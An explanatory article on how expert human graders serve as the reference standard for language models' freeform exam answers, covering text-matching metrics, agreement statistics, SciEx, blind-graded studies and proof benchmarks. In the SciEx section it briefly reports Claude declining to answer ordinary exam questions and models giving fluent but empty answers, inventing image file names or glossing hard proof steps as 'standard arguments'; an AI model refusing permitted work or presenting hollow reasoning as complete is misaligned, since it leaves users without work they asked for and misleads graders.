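# Expert human grading as the reference standard for freeform answers from language models

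## Why do freeform answers need a human grader?

Expert human grading measures how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer exam questions. People qualified in the subject, typically lecturers or trained examiners, read a model's answers and award points as they would for a student. Researchers use this method when the answers are freeform, meaning that the examinee answers in its own words and many wordings can be correct. These answers are usually proofs, explanations or essays. Researchers use the grades to measure the model's performance and as the standard for testing cheaper graders. As in ordinary exams, a script is all the answers one examinee gives to one exam, and a mark scheme (or rubric) is the written list of what content earns how many points.

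A multiple-choice exam needs no human grader because a computer can compare the chosen options with a key. But many of the questions universities ask don't fit that format. In *SciEx*, a set of university computer science exams for testing language models, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) point out that multiple choice excludes instructions such as "write a mathematical proof", and that some questions are hard to convert to multiple choice without giving the answer away.

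### One question and three answers

*Text-to-text Semantic Similarity for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Mohler and Mihalcea, 2009) includes real answers from a data structures course at the University of North Texas. One question asked for the main advantages of object-oriented programming, which bundles data with the code that works on it. The instructor's reference answer was "Abstraction and reusability."

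One student wrote that the approach makes old code easier to reuse and adapt, and that it separates complex programs into smaller classes that are easier to understand. Two graders gave this answer 5 and 4 points out of 5. Another student listed reusable components, extensibility and maintainability, and added that the approach breaks large problems into smaller ones. Both graders gave this answer 4. A third student wrote that objects have classes that programmers can change and manipulate without affecting the entire object. This answer sounds like a textbook but doesn't address the question, and both graders gave it 1.

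A program that counts the words each answer shares with the reference gets this wrong. The 5-and-4 answer and the wrong answer each share only the word "and". The list of reusable components shares nothing, so it comes last. Trimming words to their stems would help a little, because "reuse" and "reusable" would then match "reusability". "Abstraction" would still match nothing, although both good answers describe it. An answer that called abstraction and reusability the main drawbacks of the approach would contain every word of the reference.

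Mohler and Mihalcea compared programs' scores with human grades on 630 student answers. Scores from their simplest program, which compared weighted word counts, had a correlation of 0.36 with the graders' average, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The best measure in their first comparison, which used Wikipedia articles to estimate whether two texts are about the same concepts, reached 0.47. The correlation between the two graders was 0.64.

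### BLEU and ROUGE

The best-known text-matching metrics are BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, 2002), used for machine translation, and ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, 2004), common in summarisation. Both count n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). BLEU measures how much of the new text's wording also occurs in the reference, while ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording occurs in the new text. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) attributes the metrics' long popularity partly to their simplicity but mainly to an early claim that they correlate highly with human judgment. Later studies disputed that claim, even for translation.

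Short factual answers are hard to grade automatically mostly because the same answer can be written in different formats. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference answer is "8 September 2010" and a model replied with a full sentence ending in "September 8, 2010", which exact matching marks wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that this kind of matching severely underestimates models' accuracy, mostly because of variations in syntax.

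Long answers are harder for automatic metrics, which overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested ROUGE-L on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer in a paragraph or more. Submitting the question itself, copied five times, scored 20.0, ahead of two published systems at 16.1 and 18.5. Human answers, scored against other people's answers to the same question, got 21.2, while the paper's own system got 24.4. Yet volunteers who compared the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties.

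A question like "what causes traffic?" has so many good answers that two of them may share few words. Yet a text that repeats the words of the question will match some words in a good answer by luck, and a longer text will match more. The word-overlap scores of a copied question and a human explanation differed by only 1.2 points.

Newer metrics have not removed the need for a human grader. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 automatic metrics and found none that reliably matched human judgments of overall quality. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) used human judgments of 2,079 answers and found that an answer's style and length and the question's category all bias automatic metrics. Metrics that use a neural network to compare meanings, such as BERTScore, do somewhat better.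 In *MobQA* (2025), they had modest positive correlations with human judgments, while ROUGE's correlations were close to zero or negative.

### Four ways to score an answer

Text-matching metrics cost almost nothing and give the same score on every run, which is probably why papers still report them. Crowd-sourced evaluation collects judgments from many people who were not selected for subject expertise, such as paid online workers or users who vote between two answers. These people can handle varied wording, but *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) found that paid online workers, unlike English teachers, did not distinguish model-written stories from human-written ones unless they saw the two together.

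Expert graders can check whether the content is right, but they cost more per answer. In SciEx the graders were lecturers, most of whom had set the questions themselves. The remaining option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several models, given a reference answer, agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. That result concerns questions with a single correct answer, which are quite different from questions that call for a proof or an essay.

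We know that the models graded well and that ROUGE-L graded badly only because people read the answers and judged them. This is the strongest reason to keep a human grader somewhere in the process, even where a machine does nearly all of the marking.

### The reference standard and its errors

Researchers call the grades that they treat as correct in such a test the reference standard, or often the "gold standard". The label describes how they use the grades and doesn't guarantee that the grades are correct. Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement between a grader and a human reference measures consistency with that reference, not absolute correctness.

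In one example from Mohler and Mihalcea's data, students were asked what a function signature includes (roughly, the line of code that declares a function and shows how to call it). The instructor's reference answer was the function's name and the types of its parameters. One student wrote "input parameters and return type", which one grader gave 1 point and the other gave 5. Mohler and Mihalcea conceded that the reference answer may have been too narrow, because some of the literature counts the return type as part of a signature. They used the average of the two grades as their reference standard, so this answer's grade was 3.

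Averaging over more graders cancels out careless slips, but not an error that all the graders share, such as one that comes from following the same faulty reference answer.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the same answer would get the same grade from another grader or on another occasion. Validity is the degree to which the grade reflects the ability the exam is meant to measure.

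A lecturer might, perhaps without noticing, award points for technical vocabulary. This lecturer would give the smooth wrong answer about objects and classes a good grade each time, and a colleague with the same habit would agree. The grades would be almost perfectly reliable but a poor measure of who understands object-oriented programming. Caban makes a similar point about raters who score conversations with unrealistic simulated users: "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." ROUGE-L is also consistent, always giving the same answer the same score, but it scored a repeated question nearly as high as human explanations.

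The danger is more real with language models than with students. The lecturers who graded for SciEx noticed that some model answers were well written but weak in content, while in student scripts good language usually goes along with good content. A grader who has marked student scripts for years may have learned to treat fluent prose as a sign of understanding, and would then consistently grade models too generously.

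When reliability is low, a grade depends heavily on who marked the answer, so it cannot closely reflect the examinee's ability, even if each grader is sensible. A study that relies on graders should therefore report how much they agreed. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers in which paid online workers rated machine-written text and found that the papers often left this out.

### Measures of agreement

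Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two graders gave the same grade. It is easy to interpret but does not correct for chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the recordings.

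Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the obstetricians, that gives (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Basic kappa suits two graders and unordered categories, such as pass and fail. On a points scale, it treats scores of 4 and 5 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 0 and 5, so Caban recommends weighted kappa for such scales.

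Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It starts from disagreement and is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. On a numerical scale the usual choice is the squared difference, so small differences lower alpha only slightly. Alpha can also be used with any number of graders and with missing grades. Some AI papers report neither statistic. Of the 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure.

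The intraclass correlation, or ICC, captures how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between the answers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, build it from a simple model of a single measurement. Applied to grading, the grade that grader j gives to answer i is

x<sub>ij</sub> = μ + r<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall mean, r<sub>i</sub> is how far the answer's true quality lies from that mean, c<sub>j</sub> is the grader's severity (a constant tendency to give more or fewer points than others do), and v<sub>ij</sub> is noise. Writing σ² for the variance of each term, there are two common versions:

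- absolute agreement: σ<sub>r</sub>² / (σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>v</sub>²)
- consistency: σ<sub>r</sub>² / (σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>v</sub>²)

The consistency version leaves severity out. If it comes out well above the absolute version, the graders probably differ in severity.

Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely pairs of grades follow a straight line. It can be perfect even if the two graders never give the same grade, as long as their grades fall on a rising line. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between two sets of grades, in points. It is the square root of the average squared difference, so large disagreements count most. RMSE doesn't show which set of grades is higher on average, so *M-GATE* (2026), a recent language benchmark, also reports the mean signed difference, which does.

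An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Two graders mark five answers from one script, each out of 10 points.

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 24 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both exactly 1.00. Percentage agreement is zero, kappa is slightly negative (−0.09) and RMSE is 2 points. The absolute-agreement ICC is only 0.74, and alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0.68. If the pass mark is half the points, the examinee passes with Grader A and fails with Grader B. Even alpha indicates the disagreement only weakly, since it is still above 0.67, Caban's proposed minimum for exploratory work.

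Real graders show the same pattern, with added noise. In *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures*, Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (2011) extended the Texas data to 2,273 answers. The two graders, both graduate students, gave identical grades 57.7% of the time, and their grades had a correlation of 0.586. One grader averaged 4.43 points and the other 3.94, a difference that neither figure shows. On one question every student received full points, which left the correlation undefined and led Mohler and colleagues to doubt whether correlation suits short-answer grading.

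The paper lists an RMSE of 0.659 for the human graders and 0.978 for its best program. But its count of differences between the two graders gives an RMSE of about 1.32, twice the listed figure. The 0.659 is evidently each grader's distance from the average of the two, which was the reference standard. Each human was therefore compared with a standard half based on their own scores, an advantage the program did not have.

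## How does a benchmark graded by lecturers work?

SciEx shows the whole procedure, because lecturers took part in nearly every step. Dinh and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany collected ten computer science exams from 2022 to 2024, for courses including databases, computer graphics and algorithms. The human–computer interaction exam requires short analyses of a given situation, while most questions in theoretical computer science call for a proof.

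### Ten exams and seven models

The exams contain 154 questions, of which 51 are easy, 71 medium and 32 hard. The lecturers provided the difficulty level and maximum number of points for each question. They also supplied reference answers for 120 questions and the students' average score for 117.

One question on the natural language processing exam is about a search model that learns to place each query near the passages that answer it and away from passages that don't. For 2 points, the examinee had to explain why the training needs the irrelevant passages and what would happen without them. A good answer might be that the model could place everything at the same point, which would bring each query close to its passages but make the search useless. Another examinee might make the same point with an example, and a lecturer would easily recognise it.

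The researchers gave the questions to seven models one at a time, with an instruction to answer as a university student. The models could only write text, so they had to describe any drawing a question asked for. Four models also could not process images, so they received the 33 questions that involve images with the pictures missing. Each model produced 160 answers, slightly more than the number of questions, probably because some questions exist in both English and German. This gave 1,120 answers in all.

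The lecturers then graded the answers as they would grade a student's. In a simple program, they chose their exam, entered a password and picked an examinee from a list that identified the models only by number. The screen showed the question, the model's answer and a box for the score. A separate page collected the maximum points, the reference answer, the difficulty and the student average.

The lecturer entered a single number for each answer, without recording which parts had earned the points. Because the list was sorted by model, a lecturer could grade all of one model's answers before starting on the next, and an impression from the early answers could influence the later grades.

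### The grades in 2024

The table gives each model's average grade over the exams. On the German scale, 1.0 is the best, 4.0 is the lowest pass and 5.0 is the worst.

| Examinee | Share of points | German grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4V | 58.2% | 2.5 |
| Student average | 45.3% | 3.1 |
| Mixtral | 41.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8% | 3.9 |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 4.2 |
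| Llava | 21.5% | 4.3 |

Only Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4V beat the students. Llava, one of the two smallest models, came last even though it could process images.

The percentages look low mainly because the exams were hard. The average student earned less than half the points, and GPT-3.5's average grade was a pass with only about a third of them, though it didn't necessarily pass every exam. A score of 59% in SciEx therefore can't be compared directly with 59% on another test. The student average and the German grade are much better guides to how good the score is.

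Missing images explain part of the gap between the models. On English questions without images, GPT-4V scored 70.8%, Claude 69.2%, Mixtral 61.2% and Qwen 56.8%, compared with 56.5% for the students.

These grades are out of date. Exams at the University of Maryland, where law professors have given their own finals to successive OpenAI models, better show the progress since then. GPT-4 Turbo got grades from B+ down to D, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). Three semesters later, o3 earned three A+s, and its lowest grade was a B. The professors graded o3 on the same curve as their students, so an A+ put it among the best in the class.

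GPT-5.5 received grades from B+ to A+ in spring 2026. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports the professors' view that this was no clear improvement on o3 and may fit a wider plateau on legal benchmarks. They admit that the sample is small. The grading scale also leaves little room to show improvement, since a model that already gets an A+ in a course cannot score higher.

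Models have improved at least as fast in mathematics. In SciEx, most models failed the questions that required a proof. Two years later, an AI system officially took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and the contest's graders marked its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

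### What lecturers add to a score

The students had sat the same exams as the models, so SciEx can compare which questions were difficult for each. Students scored lower on the questions that lecturers had rated harder, and so did weaker models such as Mixtral and GPT-3.5. Claude and GPT-4V scored higher on harder questions, and their lead over the students was largest on the hard ones.

Dinh and colleagues suggest that some easy questions involve mathematics, which the models got wrong, while some hard ones require long texts, which the models write easily. With only 32 hard questions, a few essay-like ones could produce much of this effect. But model and student scores correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6, which also suggests that a lecturer's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

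The models also did better relative to students in English than in German. Language may not be the only reason, because only 38 of the 154 questions exist in both languages, so the German questions mostly came from different exams and may have tested different skills.

The lecturers' comments describe problems that the scores could not show. Besides well-written answers with weak content, they noticed that the models wrote at length, sometimes even when the question asked for a brief answer. Some answers merely rephrased the task or described how one might approach such a task. When asked whether a statement was true and why, models often wrote "true" and then repeated the statement or gave reasons for the opposite, which the lecturers had also seen students do.

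Claude and GPT-4V were the only models to pass the exam in theoretical computer science, and the lecturers noticed that their proofs sometimes broke down at the same points as students' proofs. Only someone who had marked the exam before would notice this. It is useful to know because a proof that fails at the one hard step may earn the same number of points as one that fails through a misreading.

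Other mistakes were less familiar. Models miscounted the words in a short text and had trouble comparing numbers. Claude sometimes declined to answer, saying it did not feel comfortable doing so, and some models got stuck in a loop. When a question asked for a drawing, a model occasionally gave the name of an image file that didn't exist.

The comments also help explain why results varied between exams. In several courses, including computer graphics, the models easily answered questions that students can answer by memorizing the lectures. In human–computer interaction, the models often lacked the course context that many of the open questions depended on.

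### Is the grading "highly reliable"?

Dinh and colleagues call their evaluation "highly reliable" and more reliable than crowd-sourced evaluation, mainly because the graders had generally set the questions themselves.

This is a good reason to expect valid grades. The person who wrote a question knows what it was meant to test and can probably tell an unusual but correct answer from one that avoids the difficulty. Lecturers have usually also read many students' attempts. But the paper has no data on reliability. It describes one expert score for each answer and gives no figure for agreement between graders, and no lecturer appears to have graded the same answers twice. The claim may well be true, but the study didn't test it.

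Examiners who write an exam may still disagree about how to grade it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines the Thai bar exam, which lawyers in Thailand must pass to become judges. Three examiners wrote three essay questions with reference answers, then all graded the same 15 answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36, well below Caban's minimum of 0.67. Almost all of the disagreement came from one question, on which the official mark scheme allowed two readings.

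Inconsistent grading among lecturers affects some SciEx comparisons more than others. Claude finished 38 points ahead of Llava, and no plausible inconsistency would reverse that. The order of the models also broadly matches their order on other public benchmarks. But Claude led GPT-4V by 1.2 points, and without a measure of grading error, we can't tell whether that gap reflects a real difference.

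A lecturer's severity is a bigger problem when comparing models with students than when comparing models with each other. A strict lecturer takes points from every model, so their ranking stays much the same. Comparing models with the student average is fair only if the lecturer was as strict with the models as the graders had been with the students.

Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the lecturers knew they were grading a machine, which may have affected their scores in either direction. The models' names were hidden, but most students write their exams by hand, so the researchers could not easily mix student and model answers. Even if they had, the models' answers would have been recognizable because they were long and often repeated the question.

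Models also had no time limit, so they could write more than a student could, and a longer answer is more likely to contain something that earns a point. But the students had taken the course and prepared for that particular exam, which gave them an advantage over models that had to rely on general knowledge. Nobody has measured how large either advantage is.

The last limit is that SciEx is small compared with other scientific benchmarks, because lecturers have little time for grading. Its results for questions with images and for hard questions are each based on about 30 questions. Lecturers also don't have time to grade every new model's answers, so Dinh and colleagues tried language models as graders. The best of these came close to the lecturers' grades for whole exams.

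### Grading models among students

The obvious improvement is blind marking, in which graders do not know that a model wrote the answer. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota had tried something similar before SciEx. Reuters reported that they used ChatGPT to answer the exams in four courses, then graded its answers blind alongside their students'. ChatGPT passed, but most students did better.

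Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, did the same with proofs in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. The course has two take-home exams, for which students have two weeks and submit typed solutions, so handwriting could not distinguish their answers from the models'. A member of the teaching team who did no grading produced three answers to each exercise with each model, submitted the best, and removed telltale formatting, such as repeated questions and too many headings. The graders received these answers mixed with 134 student submissions for the first exam and 122 for the second.

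Here, doctoral students and some of the best students from earlier years did most of the marking, rather than lecturers. But they followed a stricter procedure than Dinh and colleagues describe. The graders drafted a mark scheme, the lecturers reviewed it, and doctoral-level graders checked the first round of grades. Afterwards, all but one of the graders said they could not tell the models' answers from the students'.

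GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, scoring 46% against a pass mark of 50% and 56% against a pass mark of 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview passed both, with 62% and 92%, and outscored 36% of the students on the first exam and 58% on the second. Picking the best of three answers slightly inflates the models' scores. Some students may also have used AI, so their scores are a less certain basis for comparison than scores from a supervised exam.

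The graders in Zurich, like those in Karlsruhe, complained about answers that read smoothly but were wrong. To reject a confident false argument, a grader has to find the flaw and show that it is one. Ding and colleagues report that this took much more time and effort than confirming a correct solution.

To keep the grading blind, the Thai researchers copied the answers of eight models into answer booklets and shuffled them with the paper scripts of 42 law students. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from models. The models scored 13.1 points out of 30 on average, within the range of the students' scores but below the usual pass mark of 15.

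*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared three models with a stronger human candidate, the top scorer in India's 2023 exam for Advocates-on-Record. These are the lawyers who may file cases at the Supreme Court. Five lawyers who hold the qualification graded the top scorer's script paired with each model's, in random order and without knowing which script was which. Their rubric covered style and structure as well as law, and it took off points for invented or wrong citations. Using five graders per answer is a clear improvement on using one, but a single top-scoring script shows little about how the models compare with ordinary candidates.

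### Research problems and referees

As models began to pass university exams, mathematicians applied the method to research problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to SciEx, because the person who wrote a problem also grades the answers. Another mathematician reviewed each of its 77 problems before it was accepted. The models may search the web and use mathematical software. The problem's author reads the proof in a web interface that hides the model's name, and grades it as no progress (0 points), minor progress (1), major progress (2) or a full solution (3).

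Graders also enter eight yes-or-no marks in the interface, such as whether the proof contains a logical mistake or an invented result, and whether it reached a key insight. These marks let researchers count the kinds of remarks that lecturers made informally in SciEx. In 10% of the solutions, graders saw signs that the model had fundamentally misunderstood a concept.

GPT-5.4, the best model in the updated results, solved an estimated 49% of the problems completely. It scored 75% on follow-up questions with a single final answer, which a computer can check. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap suggests that a test of final answers alone would overstate how often the model can give a full proof.

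Schmitt and colleagues also had other mathematicians regrade some of the answers, a check that SciEx lacks. The two scores were identical 56.2% of the time and at most one point apart 89.6% of the time. One point is a large difference on a scale with only four steps, since it can separate a complete proof from an incomplete one.

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, replaced the single grader with a procedure like a journal's. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that their contributors had solved but not published, ran four AI systems on them, and recruited 30 experts as referees. Two or three referees read each solution, and most of the grading took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The AI systems went under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger.

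The referees chose among four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution passed if it needed minor revisions at most. The organisers told referees to call a revision minor if they were confident that a specialist could repair the error and they would not need to see the repair themselves. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly written it was. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict and published it with the reports.

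At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The referees repeatedly remarked that the solutions worked out routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes by only citing "standard arguments". This is a more advanced version of what the lecturers in Karlsruhe saw in 2024. The fluent but empty part may now be a single step in a long proof, and only a specialist is likely to know that the proof depends on it.

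The third batch, in October 2026, changed the scoring to discourage this. Referees scored solutions from −1 to 1 and could give a wrong solution less than zero, while a blank or openly partial one received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, a program that calls publicly available models, solved nine. These figures cannot simply be added to those from the second batch, because both the problems and the scoring were new.

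### Benchmarks without points or without lecturers

Some researchers ask experts to compare answers rather than score them. For a study of contract law, Salinas et al. (2026) had professors write 40 questions of the kind that students ask after class, along with their own answers. The professors then saw anonymous pairs of answers, by colleagues or by one of two Google systems, and chose the better one. Salinas et al. argue that such choices work better than rubrics where quality is hard to define. Stanford University (2026) reports that the AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The professors marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

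A forced choice between two answers avoids differences in severity, since a strict professor and a generous one can still prefer the same answer. But it only ranks the answers, so one wins even when both are bad. A lecturer who grades an answer also judges whether it is good enough to pass.

Other benchmarks keep the mark scheme but use a model to grade answers. In *FrontierScience* (2026), GPT-5 grades the answer to each research question against a 10-point rubric of separate items, each of which is either met or not. The stated aim is to avoid the need for human graders. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google's researchers built an automatic proof grader for others to use, but had human experts grade the proofs for all of their own main results because they did not consider the program a perfect substitute.

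*JFinBench* (2026) uses essays from Japanese financial certification exams. GPT-5.1 scores each essay by the share of the official answer's key points it covers. A second model regraded the answers, and its scores matched closely. However, no examiner graded them, so it is unknown whether examiners would have agreed with either model.

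## How closely do expert graders agree with one another?

Qualified graders often give the same answer different scores. The differences tend to be small for short mathematical questions and large for essays, but the subject only partly explains them. Researchers have measured these differences for more than a century, mostly in school and university exams, and the statistics they use apply equally well to grades for language models' answers.

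### Early experiments

In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two students' final exams in high-school English to about 200 schools, and 142 English teachers returned usable grades out of 100. The next year they did the same with one geometry exam and one history exam. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) reviews these experiments along with 13 other studies of how reliably teachers grade.

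| Script | Teachers | Lowest and highest score | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, first script | 142 | 64 and 98 | 4.0 |
| English, second script | 142 | 50 and 98 | 4.8 |
| Geometry | 138 | 28 and over 90 | 7.5 |
| History | 122 | 43 and about 90 | 7.7 |

The probable error is an old measure of spread. Half of the scores lie within that many points of the middle score. Most teachers therefore gave fairly similar scores, and a minority gave the extreme ones. But even moderate differences could decide whether a student passed. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that the student's own teacher had passed the second English script, but 22 of the 142 teachers failed it.

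The geometry teachers disagreed more than the English teachers, but with only one geometry script, we can't tell whether the subject or that particular script was responsible. The teachers also had no common mark scheme, so each decided how many points to take off for a mistake. Even when a geometry proof is plainly wrong at one step, graders can disagree about whether the rest deserves most of the points or almost none.

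Graders who worked from the same instructions agreed much more closely. A 1922 letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* describes College Board university admission exams that two readers had each graded. Their scores correlated at 0.986 in algebra and 0.956 in geometry. The readers had worked together for several days under supervisors who wanted uniform grading. A correlation doesn't show whether one reader graded more harshly than the other, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Starch and Elliott's, but they make it unlikely that geometry is inherently hard to grade.

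To test whether the differences came from the schools, Starch also had ten instructors at the University of Wisconsin grade the same ten first-year English exams. They disagreed almost as much as teachers at different schools had. One exam got 68 points from one instructor and 20 from another in the same department.

Some early researchers drew more favourable conclusions. Bolton (1927) had 22 teachers grade 24 arithmetic papers and considered their grades consistent, with an average deviation of 5.1 points out of 100. Starch had found a deviation of about the same size among his instructors and considered it large. A difference of five points can decide whether a student passes, but it hardly matters when comparing a script that deserves 50 with one that deserves 90.

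Teachers also disagreed with their own earlier grades. In one study that Brookhart and colleagues review, 30 English teachers graded five compositions twice, two months apart. One in five compositions changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse. In another, 61 teachers graded geography and history answers twice, 11 weeks apart, and the estimated reliability was only 0.25 to 0.51.

Almost a century after the first experiment, Brimi repeated it in a single American school district. Ninety teachers who had trained in a method that divides writing into traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice graded the same student essay. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it anything from 50 to 96, which covered all five letter grades. Each teacher was supposed to write their own rubric, so the training had not set how many points each trait was worth. The student also argued in the essay that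 abortion should be illegal, and Brimi admits that the teachers' own opinions may have influenced their scores.

### From mathematics to essays

England's national exams, GCSEs (taken at about 16) and A levels (at about 18), allow a better comparison of subjects because the examiners in each subject share a mark scheme and practise with it before grading. To check the grading, the exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already scored into each examiner's online queue, without identifying them. The senior examiners' score is the "definitive" one, and examiners who depart too far from it can be retrained or stopped from grading.

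In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million such comparisons for the exam regulator Ofqual, using 2017 data from 453 exam papers. They estimated how likely a candidate was to receive the grade that the definitive scores would have produced. For whole qualifications, which usually combine several papers, the probability ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature.

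An earlier Ofqual report shows the same pattern for single papers. The average probability of receiving the "correct" grade was about 95% for French, 85% for physics and just over 50% for English literature, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* gives a figure of just over 62% for history.

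This doesn't mean that half of all English literature students get a wrong grade. The definitive score is itself a judgment by one or more senior examiners, and an essay may have several defensible scores. The errors were also mostly small. In every qualification that Rhead and colleagues studied, candidates had at least a 95% chance of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it.

The probabilities also depend on how the exam divides points into grades. For each question, Rhead and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the differences between examiners' scores and the definitive score. They combined these into a distribution of errors for the whole exam. They then calculated, for every possible total score, the chance that an error would move a candidate across a grade boundary, and averaged these chances over the candidates who took the exam.

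If errors in the total mark have a standard deviation of 3 points and each grade covers 10 points, a candidate in the middle of a grade has a 90% chance of receiving it, but a candidate 1 point above the lower boundary has only a 63% chance. If each grade covered 5 points, the candidate in the middle would have only a 60% chance. Two groups of equally consistent examiners can therefore differ considerably in how often they give the correct grade.

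Still, the order of the subjects makes sense. Mathematics exams consist mostly of questions worth a few points each, with an objectively correct answer. In an essay, many points depend on a single judgment of how well the student meets a general description of good work, and examiners may reasonably differ on it. The calculation also treats machine-graded questions, such as multiple choice, as free of error, which improves the results for subjects that use them.

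Examiners often disagree slightly even on fairly short answers. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, graders gave exactly the same score as each other, or as a definitive score, on 46% to 75% of questions worth 6 points, and were within one point on 87% to 98%. Results in England were similar and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. Exact agreement was also similar, at 56%, when mathematicians regraded research-level proofs for IMProofBench, although their scale had only four steps.

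The exam boards' data could overstate how consistent examiners are, because the boards choose the answers used for monitoring and might choose easy ones. Ofqual also ran its own experiments, which let it study individual papers without compromising the boards' checks and helped it judge whether the monitoring data were a valid measure. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited up to eight or nine examiners for each of 23 exam papers, usually including the paper's principal examiner. The examiners for each paper all graded the same 100 anonymous scripts, each in a different random order.

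The examiners' totals varied somewhat more than in the monitoring data. Holmes and colleagues suggest that this was partly because no student's result was at stake. But papers with large disagreements in one dataset also tended to have them in the other, so the differences between papers probably don't result from how the boards choose answers.

The principal examiners' opinions of their colleagues support this. After the grading, the principal examiners reviewed a sample of each examiner's scores, and Holmes and colleagues dropped anyone the principal examiners rated as problematic. They dropped none of the 24 examiners recruited for mathematics but 21 of the 91 recruited for English language and literature. The results for the remaining English examiners therefore probably overstate how well an unselected group would agree.

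Experienced university assessors don't always look for the same things. In *Let's Stop the Pretence of Consistent Marking*, Bloxham, den-Outer and colleagues (2016) asked 24 UK assessors from four disciplines what distinguished better student work from worse. The assessors chose different criteria, ranked them differently and scored the work differently on them. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that judgments at this level are so complex and intuitive that some variation is inevitable.

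### True score, severity and residual error

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the main sources of error in exam grades as early as 1888. They included chance, differences in how severe graders are, and the fact that a few answers are only a sample of what a student can do. The usual model of a single grade covers the first two:

observed score = true score + grader severity + residual error

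The intraclass correlation (ICC) is based on a model in which each grade is the sum of the answer's true score, the grader's severity and residual error. The true score is the average grade that many equally qualified graders would give the answer. Severity is negative for a strict grader. Residual error covers everything else, such as a line the grader missed or an unusual opinion about one answer.

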